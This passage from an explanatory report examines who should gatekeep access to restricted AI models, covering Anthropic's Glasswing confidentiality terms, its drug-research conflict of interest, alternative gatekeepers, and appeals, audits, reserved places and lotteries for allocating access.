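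Secrecy had some justification, because a list of unrepaired flaws is more likely to leak as more people see it. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the partners had pushed for confidentiality, partly because they worried about exposing sensitive findings. The risk of leaks is a reason to control who hears about a flaw and when, but it is a weak reason to stop one hospital from warning another.

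Anthropic relaxed the terms in May. Partners could now say they belonged to Glasswing. They could also decide for themselves whether to share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups, software maintainers or the public, as long as they followed the usual rules for disclosing flaws responsibly. Gottheimer's office presented the change as a response to his letter. This is uncertain because he released the letter on May 18, the week after Anthropic began telling partners about the new terms. Tech Brew thought pressure from rivals and regulators had made the change inevitable.

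Anthropic had warned the public about these flaws, and for about five weeks it also decided who could hear the details. These accounts include no example of an attack that an earlier warning would have prevented. But the agreement also made Anthropic's claims about Mythos harder to check, because some of the people best placed to say whether the company had oversold the model couldn't freely discuss what Mythos had found.

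### Anthropic's drug research

Anthropic decides which life scientists get its strongest model, and it also does its own biology research. It has built a wet lab, where physical experiments are done, in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard. It bought the startup Coefficient Bio, reportedly for about $400 million in stock, and added Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, to its board. In June it said it would do early drug research in areas that traditional companies find financially unattractive. A spokesperson later said the lab was not specifically for drug discovery.

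A company in this position could refuse a competitor access or make it wait, and could learn the competitor's plans from its application. It could also give its own scientists a new model long before anyone else. Anthropic's scientists used Mythos Preview to design proteins while most outside biologists had no access. That was an advantage, but not necessarily an abuse, since a developer has to try out its models before it releases them.

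The Reuters report describes a conflict of interest but no case of abuse. Two people familiar with the work said Anthropic had a trust problem, because customers may worry that it will learn from their drug programs even though it walls off their data. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, replied that the company was "not competing with pharma and biotech companies" that bring drugs to market. He said that, partly because of concerns about competition, it runs no clinical trials for now and focuses on needs industry would not address.

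This should reassure a large drug company more than a small one. Bristol Myers Squibb, an Anthropic customer, loses little if Anthropic studies a rare childhood disease. But a four-person startup or a university group may be working on that disease and still be years away from a clinical trial. A reviewer could plausibly turn down such a startup because of its short record, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the refusal was unfair or just cautious.

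Anthropic developed its biology access program with the US government, so someone outside the company has had a say in it, but outsiders may not see each decision. Anthropic could keep its drug researchers away from all applications and send any that overlap with its own research to an outside reviewer, though it would have to tell the reviewer what it was working on. Google would face a similar conflict if it began vetting biologists, because its parent company, Alphabet, owns the drug developer Isomorphic Labs.

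Anthropic's corporate structure provides some protection against commercial pressure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. On matters that go to shareholders generally, a company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes. Investors would therefore struggle to force Anthropic to admit anyone who pays. But the power to replace directors does little for a biologist who wants one refusal reconsidered, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over the duty to balance interests.

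### Four possible gatekeepers

A developer isn't the only candidate for the job, and each alternative has a different weakness.

| Gatekeeper | Knowledge | Speed | Accountable to | Conflicts of interest | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model and can monitor its use | Days to weeks for most applicants | Its owners and, through contracts, its customers | Sells the model and may compete with applicants | Its own models, in countries it serves |
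| Government | Has intelligence about hostile groups | Hours to shut a model down, often much longer to approve users | Courts, legislators and voters, if the law gives them a role | Politics and national advantage | Every developer in its territory |
| Research institution | Knows its staff and their projects | Depends on its committees | Funders and regulators | Wants its own scientists to have the best tools | Its own staff |
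| Independent or international body | Relies on others for much of its information | Slow to set up, and probably slow to decide | Whoever appoints and funds it | Members may have ties to developers or governments | Any developers and countries that take part |

The US government's approvals in June showed that officials can be as secretive about their choices as any company.

Research institutions already make some decisions about access to ordinary models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a route into the company's free program in which the university assigns the seats and sends the invitations. A developer could extend this to a restricted model by giving a university, say, 20 places and letting a committee there choose the projects. Biosafety committees are a precedent. American universities that take federal money for recombinant DNA research have long needed one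 with at least five members, including two from outside the institution.

Such a committee can visit the laboratory and ask what an experiment is for. But its members also want to please their colleagues and protect their grants. Committees that approve access to genetic data can't always see what a researcher does afterwards, so the developer would still have to monitor how the model is used. Researchers without an affiliation would also have no committee to approve their access.

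Anthropic has suggested that an independent body could run projects like Glasswing, and Toh and Jain want such bodies to set the tiers of access. The European Union already has a system for the harder task of choosing individual researchers. Its Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to give certain data to researchers whom an independent national regulator has vetted. The regulator checks that applicants belong to a research organization, have no commercial interest in the work, disclose their funding and can protect the data. A platform may object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and the regulator rules on the objection.

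A similar rule for AI would let Anthropic explain why a request was dangerous without letting it choose its own critics or competitors. But the regulator would need much more technical knowledge. A mistaken approval could do far more damage, because a model can help someone make a weapon that doesn't yet exist, while a platform's data mostly records what people have already done.

Smallpox provides an international precedent. The World Health Organization allows only two laboratories to keep the live virus, one in the United States and one in Russia, and a committee of scientists reviews the research they propose. Two laboratories are few enough to watch, but in 2014 government scientists still found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. A gatekeeper for AI would have far more places to watch and no authority over countries that refused to join. The smallpox committee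 normally meets about once a year, and a committee that slow couldn't have approved anybody during the 13 days when Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon.

Several gatekeepers could also divide the work. A university could vouch for a project, officials could check for links to hostile groups, and an independent body could hear complaints. The developer could keep the power to suspend an account immediately. Anthropic already reviews applications for its highest cyber tier with the US government. But every additional participant adds delay and could leak confidential research plans.

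### Criteria, reasons and appeals

Whoever the gatekeeper is, applicants need some protection against mistakes and favoritism. The published rules of three current programs protect them to different degrees. OpenAI's program for academics gives free access to ordinary models, so it has much less need to keep people out.

| Protection | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's free program for academics |
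|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Detailed, for each tier | General requirements and contract terms | Position, field, institution and recent publications |
| Reasons for refusal | None promised | None promised | None promised |
| Another chance | Reapply after seven days | None described | Applicants who lost the first lottery stayed eligible |
| Appeal to someone else | None described | None described | None described |
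| Figures on applications | None given | None given | Applications and seats in the first round |
| Lottery | No | No | First round only |

None of these rules describes an outside audit of decisions, or places reserved for small or foreign institutions.

Published criteria help honest applicants prepare and make it easier to notice when a gatekeeper breaks its own rules, but they also help impostors prepare. Anyone can read what Anthropic asks of a small testing firm, and a patient criminal group could arrange all of it. Criteria can still be useful once public if the proof is hard to fake. A ten-year record of finding confirmed software flaws is good evidence even if the applicant knew reviewers would look for it. A gatekeeper can also publish its admission requirements and keep secret what it monitors for afterwards.

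Telling applicants why they were refused helps honest ones correct simple mistakes, such as a business registration under an old name, but it also helps dishonest ones. Anthropic encourages people to reapply if they have stronger evidence, so someone who learned what had failed could return a week later with a better forgery. In the earlier example, seven attempts gave a malicious applicant a better than even chance of approval. At one attempt a week, that would take only six weeks. Verifying identities makes this harder because reviewers can see a person's earlier applications. The gatekeeper could also explain paperwork problems in full but give only a general category of reason when it suspects deception.

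Reapplying works when the applicant's evidence was incomplete. It may not help if the reviewer misunderstood the research or wanted to keep out a competitor, because the same company will judge the new application. An appeal would instead go to someone who doesn't work for the gatekeeper and can read the whole file. If the refusal rested on secret intelligence, that person would need a security clearance, and the applicant might never learn the reason.

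Developers could reasonably object that an outsider might order them to admit someone who later builds a weapon. The appeal body could instead be able to order only a fresh review by different people, with written reasons. That would protect applicants less but leave the developer responsible for its decision. When people apply for a higher cyber tier, Anthropic already gives them access to a lower one, if they qualify, while it reviews the rest of their application. It could do the same during an appeal.

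People who lose access need a faster process than new applicants do, because they may be in the middle of an experiment. The gatekeeper should still be able to suspend an account before hearing the user's side, since a real attacker could do a lot of damage during a week of correspondence. An outsider could then review the suspension within a few days. OpenAI's biology terms describe no such review, and the company can change them by posting a new version, which usually takes effect immediately.

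### Statistics, audits and reserved places

An individual applicant can't tell whether a refusal was part of a pattern. To see one, outsiders would need figures on approvals by country, as well as on withdrawals and waiting times, broken down by field and type of institution. Figures for small groups could identify people, so a gatekeeper might have to combine several countries. A low approval rate for one group wouldn't prove bias, because that group might include more impostors or send weaker evidence.

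An outside auditor could investigate further by reading the applications. In Anthropic's case, the auditor could compare startups that work on the same diseases as Anthropic with similar startups that don't. If the competitors waited twice as long or were rejected more often, Anthropic would have to explain why. The auditor could also submit fake applications to test the vetting and check that Anthropic's drug researchers can't open customers' files. But the auditor would have to see trade secrets, and may be reluctant to find fault if the developer chooses and pays them. A regulator or an independent body could choose the auditor instead and charge the developer for the audit.

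Reserved places are meant to help deserving applicants who lose out to famous ones. Gottheimer complained that Glasswing had left out small, medium and large organizations in many industries. OpenAI announced in July that its academic program would initially accept only universities with "a high level of research activity". That rule favored big institutions, and a good mathematician at a small teaching college couldn't apply.

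The usual argument against reserving places for small and foreign applicants is that a gatekeeper may lower its standards to fill the places. Small institutions also often have weaker security, so a thief might target them. These problems are manageable if everyone has to pass the same checks and the developer pays for safer logins where an institution can't afford them. For restricted models, reviewers' time may be scarcer than places. Anthropic limits users per organization, so approving one organization doesn't take a place from another, but its reviews for the middle tier were running late. If so, reserving some of the reviewers' hours for small and foreign applicants would help more than reserving places.

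### Lotteries

A gatekeeper with more good applicants than places can choose among them by lottery. In an August 10 update to *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), OpenAI said it had received more than 13,000 applications for the first 10,000 seats in its academic program and would hold a lottery among the eligible ones. Each researcher could bring up to four collaborators, so the applications represented up to 65,000 seats. If every winner had brought a full team, only 2,000 applications, or about 15%, could have succeeded.

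A lottery makes sense when many applicants are about equally deserving and reviewers could only guess at how to rank them. Nobody gains by lobbying, and eligible universities have the same chance whether they are famous or obscure. Because selection is random, comparing the later work of winners and losers would also show how much access had helped. OpenAI says it may study how participants use ChatGPT and combine this with public data, so it could make this comparison.

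A lottery's main drawback is that it ignores differences in merit or urgency among eligible people. A team studying a current outbreak could lose to one that wants help polishing a grant application. For its next round, OpenAI replaced the lottery with 50,000 grants offered first come, first served. That is simpler, but it favors people who hear the news early and are awake when applications open. OpenAI partly made up for this by promising, in *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, to email instructions to eligible people on the waitlist before applications opened on November 23.

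Lotteries don't suit dangerous capabilities, because access is limited to prevent users from doing harm, not because places are scarce. A malicious person who has passed the checks is as likely to win as anyone else. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that vetting has approved 9,490 honest applicants and one malicious one, and the gatekeeper admits half of them by lottery. This would have a 50% chance of excluding the malicious applicant and would exclude about 4,745 honest ones. If the risk is too high, better checks or a less dangerous version of the model would be more useful.

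Some defenders also matter more than others. A lottery in April could have given Mythos Preview to 50 small consultancies and left out Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, whose software runs on a large share of the world's computers. But a gatekeeper could fairly draw lots to decide which applications to review first when many similar ones arrive at once. Each applicant would still have to pass the same checks.
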